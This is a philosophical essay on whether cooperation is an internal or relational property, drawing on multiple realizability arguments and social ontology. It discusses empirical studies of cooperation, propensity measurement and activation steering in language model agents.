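In the 1950s some philosophers held that each kind of sensation is a kind of brain process, just as water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all feel pain, although their brains are very different. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* reports that he thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological properties have different physical realizations in different creatures. If pain is one of these properties, it can't be identical with any one of the states that realize it. If it were identical with two different states, P₁ and P₂, those states would have to be identical with each other.

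Fodor (1974) extended this argument to other sciences in *Special Sciences*, which rejects a simple picture of how one science reduces to another. Ruth Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* illustrates that picture with an example from cooking. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. If we identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, the cooks' law follows from chemistry. Philosophers call such identifications bridge laws.

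Economics doesn't seem to reduce in this way. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. People have paid each other by handing over banknotes, giving strings of shells and signing cheques. A bridge law for monetary exchange would therefore have the form

S*x* ≡ P₁*x* ∨ P₂*x* ∨ … ∨ Pₙ*x*

where S is "is a monetary exchange", each P is a physical description, and ∨ means "or". Fodor accepted that each particular exchange is a physical event. But he denied that the list on the right describes a natural kind, by which he meant a property that figures in the laws of a science. Physics has no laws about events that involve either paper, shells or ink, so it has no counterpart to Gresham's law.

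Jaegwon Kim objected in 1992 that a property with very different realizers may not support laws. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a collector has examined only jadeite, and all of it was green, her samples give her no reason to expect nephrite to be green, so she can't generalise about jade. Likewise, if pain in humans and pain in octopuses are different physical kinds, experiments on humans may tell us little about octopuses. Fodor's defenders can answer that economists generalise successfully about money even though people use many different things as money. But these defenders still have to explain why such different things obey the same laws.

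Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, also criticises the argument. He separates two claims that many philosophers thought it had refuted: that physics can explain every individual event that the other sciences can, and that physics can explain every law of those sciences. Both claims are about explanation, whereas the internal view is about how to define a word that people apply to one agent. So even if either claim is false, it doesn't follow that cooperation is extrinsic.

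### Teams and their members

In the philosophy of social science, multiple realization became the standard reason for denying that social facts reduce to facts about individuals. *Rescuing Ontological Individualism* (Guala 2022) describes the received view that facts about individuals determine all the social facts, but many different arrangements of individuals can realize the same social property. Suppose children from poorer families leave school earlier. Some families may doubt that education would help their children find work, while others can't afford it. A sociologist can describe the link between class and leaving school without listing every mechanism.

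Hansson Wahlberg (2017), in *Why the social sciences are irreducible*, agrees that the social sciences don't reduce to a science of individuals, but he thinks multiple realization isn't the reason. In Fodor's formula, the same *x* appears on both sides, so whatever is a team must also fit some description of individuals and their relations. The argument from multiple realization therefore assumes that each particular team is just its members, related in the right way.

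Hansson Wahlberg gives several reasons to reject this assumption. The members existed before the team did. A team can also replace a member and remain the same team, whereas replacing one person in a collection of particular people gives a different collection. And as the law professor William Jethro Brown pointed out in 1905, the same people can register themselves as two distinct companies.

Identifying a team with only the parts of its members' lives during which they belong to it still fails, because a club could happen to have the same members as the US Supreme Court for as long as both existed and still not be the Court. Counting the members' obligations to one another as further parts of each group would distinguish the two, but Hansson Wahlberg doubts that anyone who wanted to reduce groups to individuals would accept such abstract parts.

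He concludes that if teams exist, people compose them without being identical to them. In that case the members don't have the property of being a team, so they can't realize it in the sense that Fodor's followers intended. He allows that teams have many realizations, but only in a weaker sense, in which facts about individuals underlie each team.

*Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups* proposes instead that a group is a collection of roles, which different people can fill at different times. On this view, a philosophy department can survive a resignation. It also differs from a bowling team made up of the same professors, because the two groups consist of different roles.

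Much of this dispute doesn't apply to cooperation. When two agents cooperate, the relation holds between them, and no third thing need come into existence. In this respect, "cooperate" is more like "are neighbours" than "is a company". Hansson Wahlberg's argument therefore doesn't prevent cooperation from having many realizations. His example of two companies is more relevant to the internal view, because it shows that knowing who the members are isn't enough to know which social facts hold.

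### Facts that aren't about anyone

Brian Epstein argues that even all the facts about individuals don't determine the social facts. In one of his examples, which Guala discusses, a power surge breaks the refrigerators at several Starbucks shops. The milk spoils, and the company, which was already struggling, becomes insolvent while its owners, employees and accountants are asleep. Epstein also points out that the winner of the 2000 US presidential election depended partly on incompletely punched ballot cards in Florida, and that nobody could be a cellist if there were no cellos.

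Guala replies that individualists are committed only to a claim about *projectible* social properties, the ones that support prediction and explanation. Economists' models include revenues and costs but not refrigerators, and the surge matters to economists only because it affects revenues and costs. Guala claims only that individualism is harder to refute than Epstein thinks, not that it has been proved.

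His reply is reasonable about what economists need. It helps less with definitions, because someone who asks whether a particular company is insolvent, or whether two agents are cooperating, isn't asking for a generalisation. It also wouldn't support the internal view, which is about one agent rather than everybody together.

Epstein's examples cast further doubt on the idea that the states of both partners together determine whether they cooperate. Suppose two AI agents are editing a shared file, each correcting the other's mistakes. The link between their machines fails, and each continues to edit its own copy. At first nothing has changed in either agent, but neither can now correct the other's mistakes, so whether they are still working together depends partly on the link between them.

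### People, language models and short programs

Different mechanisms seem able to produce cooperation. Two people may cooperate in a repeated game because each remembers what the other did and wants to be fair. Two agents built on language models may do so because of their weights and a few lines in their prompts. Two copies of FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove its partner will, can cooperate in a game they play only once.

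Two systems can differ physically and still realize a relation in the same way. Larry Shapiro, whom Guala quotes, compares a steel waiter's corkscrew with an aluminium one. Both pull corks because they are rigid, so the difference in metal doesn't make them two kinds of realization. A device that pushes the cork out by pumping air under it would be a better candidate for a second kind. Similarly, running one language model on two makes of chip probably doesn't give two realizations of cooperation. A person who remembers past favours and a program that searches for proofs are more likely to count as two, because they differ in what leads them to cooperate.

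There may also be limits on what can realize a mental state. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* argues that Putnam's bet was much less safe than it seemed, because a state's function restricts what can perform it. For example, a brain's colour plays no part in its function, but plausibly no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. The brain's information-carrying processes are also closely tied to those that keep its cells alive. The paper holds that multiple realization is more likely for very specific capacities, since they depend on fewer of the brain's properties. If cooperation requires everything involved in a human friendship, software may be incapable of it. Tracking whether a partner has kept its side of a deal seems much easier to realize in software.

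Another warning in the same work applies to experiments on cooperation. A chess program can speak its move, show it on a screen or push a piece across the board, and people understand the move in each case. This shows that the output can take several forms, but not that several kinds of process could have found the move. Likewise, a person and a program that both choose "cooperate" may share an output without being in the same functional state. Multiple realization requires them to have more in common than that output.

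Kim's objection about jade also applies here, because some generalisations about cooperation hold for one kind of agent but not another. An accidental defection sets off retaliation between two Tit-for-Tat players but makes no difference to a program that always cooperates. Rewording a prompt can change what a language model does but has no effect on a program that never reads one. So a researcher who has studied only people can't assume that her findings hold for AI agents just because the word "cooperation" applies to both.

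Other generalisations depend on the payoffs and hold whatever the players are made of. For example, a player that always defects will do well against one that always cooperates, whether they are people or programs. This favours a relational definition in game theory, where payoffs explain a great deal. But predicting how a particular agent will respond to a mistake or a new partner also requires knowing about its mechanism, so one definition may not serve both purposes.

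### The same state in different surroundings

If cooperation can be realized in many ways, we can't define it by one mechanism, such as a particular pattern in a model's weights, because another model or a person could cooperate without that pattern. But few defenders of the internal view would want such a definition. They can define cooperation by a functional state that many mechanisms can realize, such as being disposed to help partners who help in return. Similarly, fragile things differ in their atomic structure, but most philosophers consider fragility an internal property.

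It may help to put the point in terms of functions. Let *s* be everything about an agent's internal state and *e* everything about its surroundings. The internal view says that whether the agent cooperates, C, depends on *s* alone:

C = *f*(*s*)

Multiple realization means that two different states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, can give the same result, so *f*(*s*₁) = *f*(*s*₂). This is consistent with the internal view. For example, 3 and −3 have the same square, but a number's square still depends only on the number.

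The threat to the internal view comes from the converse case. If an agent in state *s* cooperates in surroundings *e*₁, and a duplicate in the same state doesn't cooperate in surroundings *e*₂, no function *f*(*s*) can give the right answer for both. Describing *s* more abstractly doesn't help, because the duplicates share every internal property, including functional ones.

| Pattern | Example | What it rules out |
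|---|---|---|
| Different internal states, same relation | Two people cooperate, and so do two programs with quite different mechanisms | Defining cooperation by one internal mechanism |
| Same internal state, different relations | Duplicates do the same thing, but only one has a partner who responds | Defining cooperation by internal states of any kind |

Greg Currie gives a simple example of the converse pattern, also quoted by Guala. Smith wants to vote and raises his arm. Those are facts about Smith, but he votes only if he is in the right social setting, such as a meeting voting by show of hands. A duplicate who wrongly believed he was at such a meeting could have the same wish and make the same gesture without voting. In *Social Ontology*, Epstein (2025) finds another example in Samuel von Pufendorf's 1672 work on property. In some societies a person who captures an animal on somebody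 else's land owns it, while in others the landowner does. Two hunters in different societies could therefore be in the same state, holding the same kind of animal, and only one would own it.

Guala would answer that arm-raising is irrelevant to any interesting generalisation about elections. That irrelevance may explain why political scientists seldom discuss arm-raising, but it doesn't make the duplicate's gesture a vote.

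The converse argument needs a separate pair of duplicates for each word. It works for owning and voting, but not for being racist in the sense of being prejudiced against certain ethnic groups. In Guala's example, John's attitudes are enough to make him racist, without a certificate or anyone's recognition, so his duplicates would be racist too. Trusting, as an attitude, seems closer to John's case, and the act of cooperating seems closer to voting. The trait of being cooperative can resemble either case, depending on whether we define it by the partners an agent might have or by the partners it actually has.

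Multiple realization is easy to confuse with the converse argument because a "functional" role can belong to a system inside the agent or to one that includes other people. An agent's memory of a broken promise has the same function in any duplicate of the agent, but a duplicate of a baseball team's catcher, alone on a beach, doesn't play that role for any team. Multiple realization may give us a reason to define cooperation by function instead of mechanism, but we can't infer from it whether the relevant system is the agent or something larger.

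### Realizers that extend beyond the agent

In *Two Views of Realization* (2001), the philosopher Robert Wilson offers a way to describe these larger systems. He writes that the standard view of realization assumes both that a realizer determines the property it realizes (the sufficiency thesis) and that it physically makes up the individual that has the property (the constitutivity thesis). Wilson argues that typically no single candidate realizer satisfies both.

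Smith's wish and his raised arm belong to him when he votes, but they aren't sufficient for voting. Adding the meeting, the motion and the chairman's call for votes makes them sufficient, but most of that total isn't part of Smith. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, mentions Sydney Shoemaker's related distinction between core and total realizations. Roughly, the core realization is the state that plays the central part, and the total realization is everything that together suffices. On Wilson's view, a realization can be wide, meaning that the total realization extends beyond the individual.

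The act of cooperating plausibly has a wide realization. Its core may be an agent's readiness to adjust its plans to a partner's, but the total realization also includes a partner that responds and a connection between them. A person could replace the agent, or a language model could replace the partner, without ending the cooperation. So cooperation can be realized in many ways even if every realization is wide.

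An agent cannot cooperate without a partner, just as a match cannot burn without oxygen. A defender of the internal view might call the partner, like the oxygen, a mere background condition. That is a good reply about flammability, since a match in a vacuum is still flammable, but a poor one about burning or the act of cooperating.

Wide realization favours neither the relational nor the norm-based view, because the surroundings that complete the total realization might be a partner's behaviour, a set of rules, or both. The copy of the purchasing agent that shares its forecast under a supply contract has both a partner and a rule in its surroundings. Calling its cooperation wide therefore doesn't settle whether the rule is part of what makes it cooperation.

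### Three people and a bot

Experiments with AI partners seem to directly test whether cooperation can stay the same when the kind of partner changes. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 participants play a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI.

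In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by half, and all four players shared it equally, so each token a player contributed returned 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 tokens to that player. If everyone contributed everything, each player would end the round with 150 tokens, compared with 100 if nobody contributed. But a player who kept everything while the other three contributed everything would end with 100 + 300 × 0.375 = 212.5 tokens, and the others with 112.5 each.

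The bot followed one of three rules: always contribute 100 tokens, always contribute nothing, or match the group's average from the previous round. Participants didn't know the rule, and after each round they saw only the group's total and their own payoff.

Earlier studies had found that people in pairs cooperate less with machines, so Mutzner and colleagues predicted lower contributions in the groups with an "AI". They didn't find this. Average contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 under both labels. People gave more when they or the others had given more in the previous round. The bot's rule made no significant difference.

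A non-significant difference may only mean that the sample was too small to detect one, so the researchers also tested whether they could rule out an effect of 5 tokens or more in either direction. They estimated that people contributed 0.4 tokens less under the AI label, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 tokens more. The interval lies within the 5-token limits, which supports the claim that any effect was small.

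This result warrants some caution. Mutzner and colleagues hadn't included the equivalence test in their preregistered plan. Their model allows for differences between individuals but not between the roughly 80 groups. Because members of a group reacted to one another, the true interval may be wider. The comparison also appears to hold the previous round's contributions constant, which could hide part of a difference that built up over several rounds. Finally, 44 participants doubted what the researchers had told them about their group. Without them, the estimated effect of the label in the main model rose from about 1 token to about 3, but it was still not significant.

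Participants' views about norms were also similar, with no significant difference between the labels in how socially acceptable they rated each contribution. On a four-point scale, they rated contributing nothing at 1.3, 50 tokens at 3.21, and either 75 or 100 at 3.45. But they reported being slightly less inclined to align their behaviour with the group's expectations when one member was supposedly an AI. They also saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate, although they considered it trustworthy and part of the team.

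Mutzner and colleagues call the result "bounded normative equivalence", meaning that people followed cooperative norms in much the same way under both labels, as long as they saw only the group's total. They don't claim that people regard AI as morally equal to human partners, equally trustworthy or interchangeable with them. This boundary matters because a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues found less cooperation when people believed that all their partners were machines.

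The fourth player in the experiment was a short program under both labels, and only the participants' belief about it varied. The result therefore concerns how people behave when they hold different beliefs about a partner. It doesn't show that people had the same relation with a different kind of partner. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare a real person, a language model and a simple program in the same position.

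It is also unclear whether participants cooperated with the bot at all. They contributed about as much in groups where the bot gave nothing as in groups where it gave everything. If contributing were enough to count as cooperating with the bot, they would have been cooperating even with a bot that took its share of the pot and never put anything in. It is more accurate to say that they contributed to a group whose members they couldn't tell apart. Only the bot that matched the group's average responded to what the others did, and participants couldn't see which part of the total came from it.

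Mutzner and colleagues suggest that "socialness" is partly a property of agents' minds and partly emerges from the rules and feedback that govern their interactions. The converse argument supports something like this, but the experiment gives it little support because the payoffs and the form of feedback were the same in every condition, so the results can't show what would have happened under different ones.

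After the ten rounds, each participant played a single Prisoner's Dilemma, supposedly with another member of the group. The partner was actually a simulation that always cooperated. In most conditions, about half the participants chose to cooperate. They cooperated with nobody, although they would have pressed the same button for the same reasons if the partner had been real.

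## What measurements of AI agents can and cannot show

As the simulated partner shows, a complete record of what an agent does may not be enough to tell whether it cooperated with anyone. The same is true of a complete record of what happens inside it. Any instrument that examines only the agent would give the same readings for two duplicates, even if one were cooperating and the other weren't.

Measurements are more directly relevant to cooperativeness, the trait for which the internal view is strongest. Defenders of that view would like cooperativeness to be a stable level that an evaluator can estimate from some tasks and use to predict behaviour on others. If agents have no such level, the trait could still be defined internally, but the definition would have to specify what the agent does in each situation.

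### A level for the agent and an interval for the task

Evaluators usually treat a capability as something an agent can't have too much of. Propensities are different, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, because too much caution can spoil a decision just as too little can. They give each system a level, θ, on a scale for the propensity, and each task an interval from L to U. A system is likely to succeed at the task if its level lies inside the interval:

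P(success) = A × σ(*a*(θ − L)) × σ(*a*(U − θ))

Here σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when *x* is 0. The first σ is small if the system has too little of the propensity, and the second is small if it has too much. The number *a* sets how steeply the probability falls near the ends of the interval, and A scales the result to equal 1 at the midpoint. If U is infinite, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to a standard one for capabilities.

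Suppose a purchasing agent is at +1 on a scale of cooperativeness that runs from −3 (refuses all joint work) to +3 (helps a partner at any cost). It has to decide whether to share a lorry with another firm, which would save money. The interval for this task is [−1, +3], because only an agent with a strong preference for working alone would refuse. The agent is at the midpoint of this interval, so its probability of success is 1.

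In another task, a partner asks for the agent's delivery slot only because it prefers that slot, while the agent is trying to keep its own firm's costs down. The interval is [−3, 0], so an agent at +1 is too accommodating. Romero-Alvarado's group makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals by adding e^(1/*r*) − 1 to *a*, where *r* is half the interval's width. With a basic steepness of 1 and *r* = 1.5, *a* becomes 1.95. The first σ is then almost 1, the second is σ(−1.95) = 0.125, and A is 1.11, so the probability of success is about 0.14 and the agent will probably give the slot away.

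To estimate θ, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give a system many tasks and find the level at which its observed successes and failures are most likely. They measured four propensities in twelve language models: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They did not measure cooperativeness. Each model answered about 250 multiple-choice questions per propensity, once with no system prompt and once under each of seven prompts specifying a level from −3 to +3. The correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. One exception was a Nemotron model that hardly responded to requests for introversion, with a correlation of 0.12.

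If the agent is just the model, then most of these agents have whatever level their operator asks for. But if the prompt is part of the agent, the researchers measured several agents built on each model. The result fits the internal, relational and norm-based views, because all three allow agents with different prompts to have different levels.

Prediction on new tasks is a harder test. The researchers took six existing benchmarks that weren't designed around a propensity, such as a civil service examination, and trained classifiers to predict which questions each of twelve models would get right. The classifiers used ratings of the capabilities each question required, either alone or with ratings of the propensities it required. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On benchmarks not used in training,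 adding the propensity ratings raised this chance by 0.019 on average, with gains for ten of the twelve models. On benchmarks used in training, the gain was only 0.0015 and not significant.

If models had no stable tendencies, the extra ratings shouldn't have helped on unseen benchmarks. The gain is therefore some evidence, though small, for stable levels. It doesn't show that "cooperative" names such a level, because a relational theorist can accept that agents have stable tendencies that help cause cooperation.

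The formula also assumes that one number describes the system and everything else is a property of the task, which is what a defender of the internal view would like to establish. The calculation finds a best-fitting level even when no single level describes the system. For example, an agent that always helps partners built on its own model and never helps others might score near the middle of the scale, although it never behaves like a moderately cooperative agent. An evaluator would have to check how well the level fits the answers to notice this.

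### Where the zero lies on a scale of cooperativeness

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness. GPT-4o wrote the test items from expert-drafted guides. It designed each item to separate two neighbouring levels, such as +1 and +2, and recorded the item's intended interval. GPT-5.1 then used the guide to assign each item an interval, without access to the intended one.

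For cooperativeness, the two intervals matched exactly on 261 of 420 items (62.1%), and both ends were within one level on 97.1%. This was the best agreement among the propensities with 420 items. Across all 8,376 items in the battery, the intervals matched exactly on 30.5%, and both ends were within one level on 83.2%.

These figures measure only whether the items are consistent with the guides. Romero and colleagues did not score any AI systems, and they point out that when a model generates an item from the same guide, there is no independent truth about the item's right interval. The agreement could have been just as good if no agent had a stable level of cooperativeness, so it supports neither the internal view nor its rivals.

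The guide itself is more relevant to the definition. An agent at −3 refuses to pool its power grid with a neighbour's, even though refusing will destroy its own sector. One at +2 might sign a partner's failed audit to share the blame, and so bring an investigation on its own department. At level 0, the agent "follows the explicit mandate", cooperating when joint work raises expected value and declining when it doesn't. A mandate is a deployment norm, so the scale's zero point appears to depend on a norm.

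Each item in the battery states a goal, and the correct answer is the one that serves it. In one item, a partner asks an agent to swap computing shifts, which would slow the agent by 5% and reduce its bonus slightly. Agreeing counts as over-cooperation because the agent's goal is to maximise its own efficiency and bonuses. If the goal were to keep the partner's work on schedule, agreeing might be correct. A defender of the internal view could compare the goal to the freezing point of water, which sets the zero of the Celsius scale without making a stone's temperature a relation between the stone and water. That comparison would hold if the goal only labelled a point on the scale, but it also determines which answer is correct.

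The slider measure of social value orientation includes no such mandate, so it would count a small sacrifice for someone else's gain as a sign of generosity, whatever the participant's employer wanted. The battery's guide distinguishes the two ideas, so an agent could be prosocial by one measure and too cooperative by the other without contradiction.

Even so, the mandate has a limited role in the battery. In one item, an agent is competing in a solo programming tournament that bans collaboration, and a rival asks it to share its code. Sharing would break the rules, and the guide places it at the extreme end of the scale, +3. But the guide still describes sharing as cooperating, only far too much. The rules determine how much cooperation is right. People use the word in a similar way when they call colluding bidders cooperative with each other.

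Including a norm in the definition of level 0 also doesn't make the level extrinsic, because each test item states the goal and any rules in the text that the system reads. A system that tends to serve whatever goal it reads will be at level 0, and so will its duplicates. The case of the two purchasing agent copies is different because neither copy has opened the files containing the supply contract and the auction rules. A test item could imitate this by hiding the rules from the system, but then both copies would give the same answer and only the scoring key would differ.

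### Testing a model and testing a deployment

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, doubt that tests of a model can establish how it will behave in use. Their subject is alignment, roughly whether a system acts as people intend, and not cooperation in particular. They write deployed behaviour, B, as

B = *f*(M, S, C)

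where M is the model's weights and C is the context of deployment, including its users, the kind of work and how people oversee it. S is the scaffolding, meaning the prompt, memory, tools, user interface and means of retrieving documents.

In one thought experiment, two clinics use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other adds instructions to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before recommending anything. When asked about a drug interaction, the first system answers and the second asks for more information. The model (M) is the same in both clinics but the behavior (B) differs, so nobody could work out B by studying M alone unless S and C were fixed or made no difference.

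This argument is logically hard to dispute, but how much it matters depends on what evaluators leave out. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore had two trained coders examine what 16 benchmarks measure. None scored whether a model's output helps the user to check it. Only one, a test of customer-service agents called τ-bench, got even partial credit for measuring users' control over how the model reaches its answers. The coders worked from a list of features drawn mainly from research on human–computer interaction, and the researchers accept that a list from another field would give different results.

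They also tested how much scaffolding matters. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, which gave 180 transcripts. One prompt was plain. Each of the others told the model either to clarify the request, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer. Two raters who didn't know which prompt the model had received scored each transcript from 0 to 2. The table shows the average scores for helping the user check the answer, based on the 12 questions that left out information the model needed.

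| Model | Plain prompt | Clarify first | Plan first | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the weights alone determined this behaviour, the scores in each row would differ only by chance. Claude's clearly differ by more than that, since the last prompt raised its score to the maximum on all 12 questions. The differences in Llama's scores could be chance (p = 0.063). GPT-4o's scores are flat, but 12 answers per prompt are too few to rule out a modest effect.

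But the researchers varied only the system prompt, which is part of the agent on the wider boundary. They were therefore comparing agents that differed internally, and the internal view is consistent with such agents behaving differently. A test of whether surroundings matter would keep M and S the same and vary C. Behaviour would presumably vary then too, since an agent gives different answers when its customers ask different questions. That still wouldn't refute the internal view, because an agent can behave differently while keeping the same dispositions.

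The paper's title claims that deployed alignment "cannot be inferred from" certain tests. This is different from claiming that internal properties don't define it. For example, a woman's blood group is an internal property even though it can't be inferred from her height.

Someone can therefore accept everything Vishwarupe's group say about evaluation and still hold that being cooperative consists entirely in the states of the whole agent. On that view, testing the model is inadequate because it examines only part of the agent.

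### When the wording, the partner or the role changes

Changing the wording of a game without changing its payoffs has a very large effect on how much some models cooperate. We would expect little effect if being cooperative were a simple trait, such as giving a fixed weight to other people's gains.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four models played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. When the prompt asked only for a choice between "Cooperate" and "Defect", the three larger models cooperated in every round, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, nearly always defected. When asked to reason step by step, Llama-3-70B defected in almost every round. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs did not reduce the larger models' cooperation, but replacing the two action words with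 neutral labels did. In a further 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, no model settled into consistent cooperation on any dilemma.

Rewording the same information can change how much a model cooperates. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partner was to them, then restated this as a difference, so that "90% similar" became "10% different". Gemini and GPT models behaved much as before, DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, and Gemma stopped cooperating except with a partner described as 0% different. The language of the prompt can also have an effect. In a public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation started at roughly 40–60% and then fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

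Other results point to more stability. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), researchers reworded a public goods game as a "community project initiative" without changing its mechanics. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed a great deal. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but still tended to defect. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues, which found that chat models had stable signatures, such as levels of cooperation and spite, across a range of repeated games. Stability seems to depend on the model and on what changes in the game, so researchers can't assume it or rule it out in advance.

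Rewording a prompt can also introduce a norm. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes two prompts for the same ten-round game with the same payoffs. One offers the usual choice between cooperating and defecting, while the other offers a choice between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". If a model defected less under the second prompt, it might be following a norm of fairness or avoiding an unpleasant word, and we couldn't tell which from its choices in that game alone.

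The largest shifts in behavior come from moral dilemmas instead of games. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models three simulated jobs, each with a difficult decision. In one, a technical support agent has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes and ran every combination 100 times. With the stakes held fixed, paraphrasing changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

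Behaviour in one scenario was also a poor guide to behaviour in another. Libert and colleagues combined four measures of coherence, including stability under paraphrase, into a score with a maximum of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 when it had to respond to a chemical leak and 0.21 when a customer asked about data policies.

They offer two explanations and say the data are compatible with both. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no policy apart from its responses to particular wordings. If the second explanation is right, a cooperative trait measured once might not be reliable everywhere. That wouldn't refute the internal view, because responding differently to different wordings is also a disposition that duplicates share. The scenarios also didn't involve cooperation between players, so they show how unstable models' decisions can be, but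 not that cooperation is equally unstable.

People often respond more than models do when their partner changes. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and only 28.5% when the experimenters shuffled partners. Most of the models didn't show this drop, and several kept cooperating by default. But models do respond to who they play with. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told four models that they were playing a public goods game with either "another AI agent" or themselves, and this significantly changed how much they cooperated. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired a larger model with the defecting Llama-3-8B, the larger model's cooperation collapsed, whereas two large models playing each other kept cooperating throughout.

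An agent's assigned role can affect its behavior as much as its partner does. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Dictator Game, in which one player divides 100 units of money between itself and an anonymous recipient. The same model made generous or selfish divisions depending on a single word of the persona in its prompt. Under the wider boundary, which includes the prompt as part of the agent, the generous and selfish players are different agents.

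Each of the main kinds of result has an explanation on the internal view and another on its rivals:

| Result | If the internal view is true | If the internal view is false |
|---|---|---|
| New labels or a new language change a model's choices | The model has a disposition that depends on wording, and its duplicates share it | Wording affects what the model does, but partners or norms determine whether that is cooperating |
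| A large model stops cooperating with a partner that defects | The model is disposed throughout to cooperate only with partners who do the same | Cooperation needs a responsive partner, so it ended when the partner kept defecting |
| Models cooperate as much with shuffled partners as with fixed ones | They have a strong internal tendency to cooperate | They make similar choices but stand in different relations to lasting and passing partners |
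| A new story around the same game changes little | The trait is stable | The partners and payoffs that define cooperation stayed the same |

All four results are consistent with both views. They count against one version of the internal view, on which every AI agent has a single level of cooperativeness that it shows however the choice is worded. That version is implausible for Gemma and for the models that cooperated only when the action was called "Cooperate". A defender can propose more complicated dispositions instead, but that makes the definition harder to use. To decide between the two views, we'd need a different kind of evidence, such as whether competent speakers apply the word "cooperative" to both agents in a pair of duplicates.

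Rates of cooperation can also hide differences between agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares people and language models playing a repeated dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Groups of models could reproduce how cooperation developed in human groups, but individual models followed different rules from individual people. An evaluator who saw only the group's average might wrongly conclude that the models had human-like dispositions.

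### Cooperation and trust inside a language model

Researchers can look for a cooperative trait more directly by examining the model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that is associated with a concept. They can then shift the activations along that direction, which is called steering, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. If behaviour changes, the direction has a causal influence on it.

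Finding a concept in a model is easier than showing that the concept guides what the model does. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal representation of trust in GPT-J-6B, an older model, with concepts from five theories of trust. The best match was Castelfranchi's theory, which holds that trust consists of goals and beliefs. The result shows how the model relates trust to other ideas, but a model may represent trust without trusting anyone, just as a suspicious person may understand trust without trusting anyone. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) tests whether a simple classifier can tell from a model's activations if a story describes someone as trustworthy. Success would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model relies on people it represents as trustworthy.

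Lekeas and Stamatopoulos decoded the activations after each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, the model that nearly always defected, as if that layer were the last. Through about the first three quarters of the layers, defection was more likely. The probability of cooperating then rose to 0.95 just before the final layer, which brought it back down to 0.39. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B showed a similar late rise but a smaller drop at the end, which may help to explain why they cooperated. The researchers could move Llama-3-8B from certain defection to almost certain cooperation by fixing the strength of a single direction at one position in one layer, and each increase in strength raised the probability of cooperating.

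The direction appears to control cooperation, but this does not favor a simple internal view over a relational one, because on both views internal states cause an agent's choices. The direction may also control the model's attraction to a word instead of its readiness to work with a partner. The effect disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the mechanism "word-triggered".

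Other experiments partly avoid this problem. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), the small model Gemma-2B played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which it answered "green" to cooperate and "blue" to defect. To shift the probabilities of the two colours, the researchers steered features that an auxiliary network had extracted from the model's activations, including one labelled "sacrifice". The prompt still explained what the colours meant, but the model didn't have to choose a morally loaded word.

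In the study of altruism, researchers identified features that differed between the generous and the selfish personas, altered them to see whether the divisions of money changed, and repeated the changes in other decisions. A feature that made a model more generous across many kinds of decision would be a better candidate for a cooperative trait than one that did so in a single game. But it might be one of several mechanisms that produce the trait, and another model could be just as generous without it.

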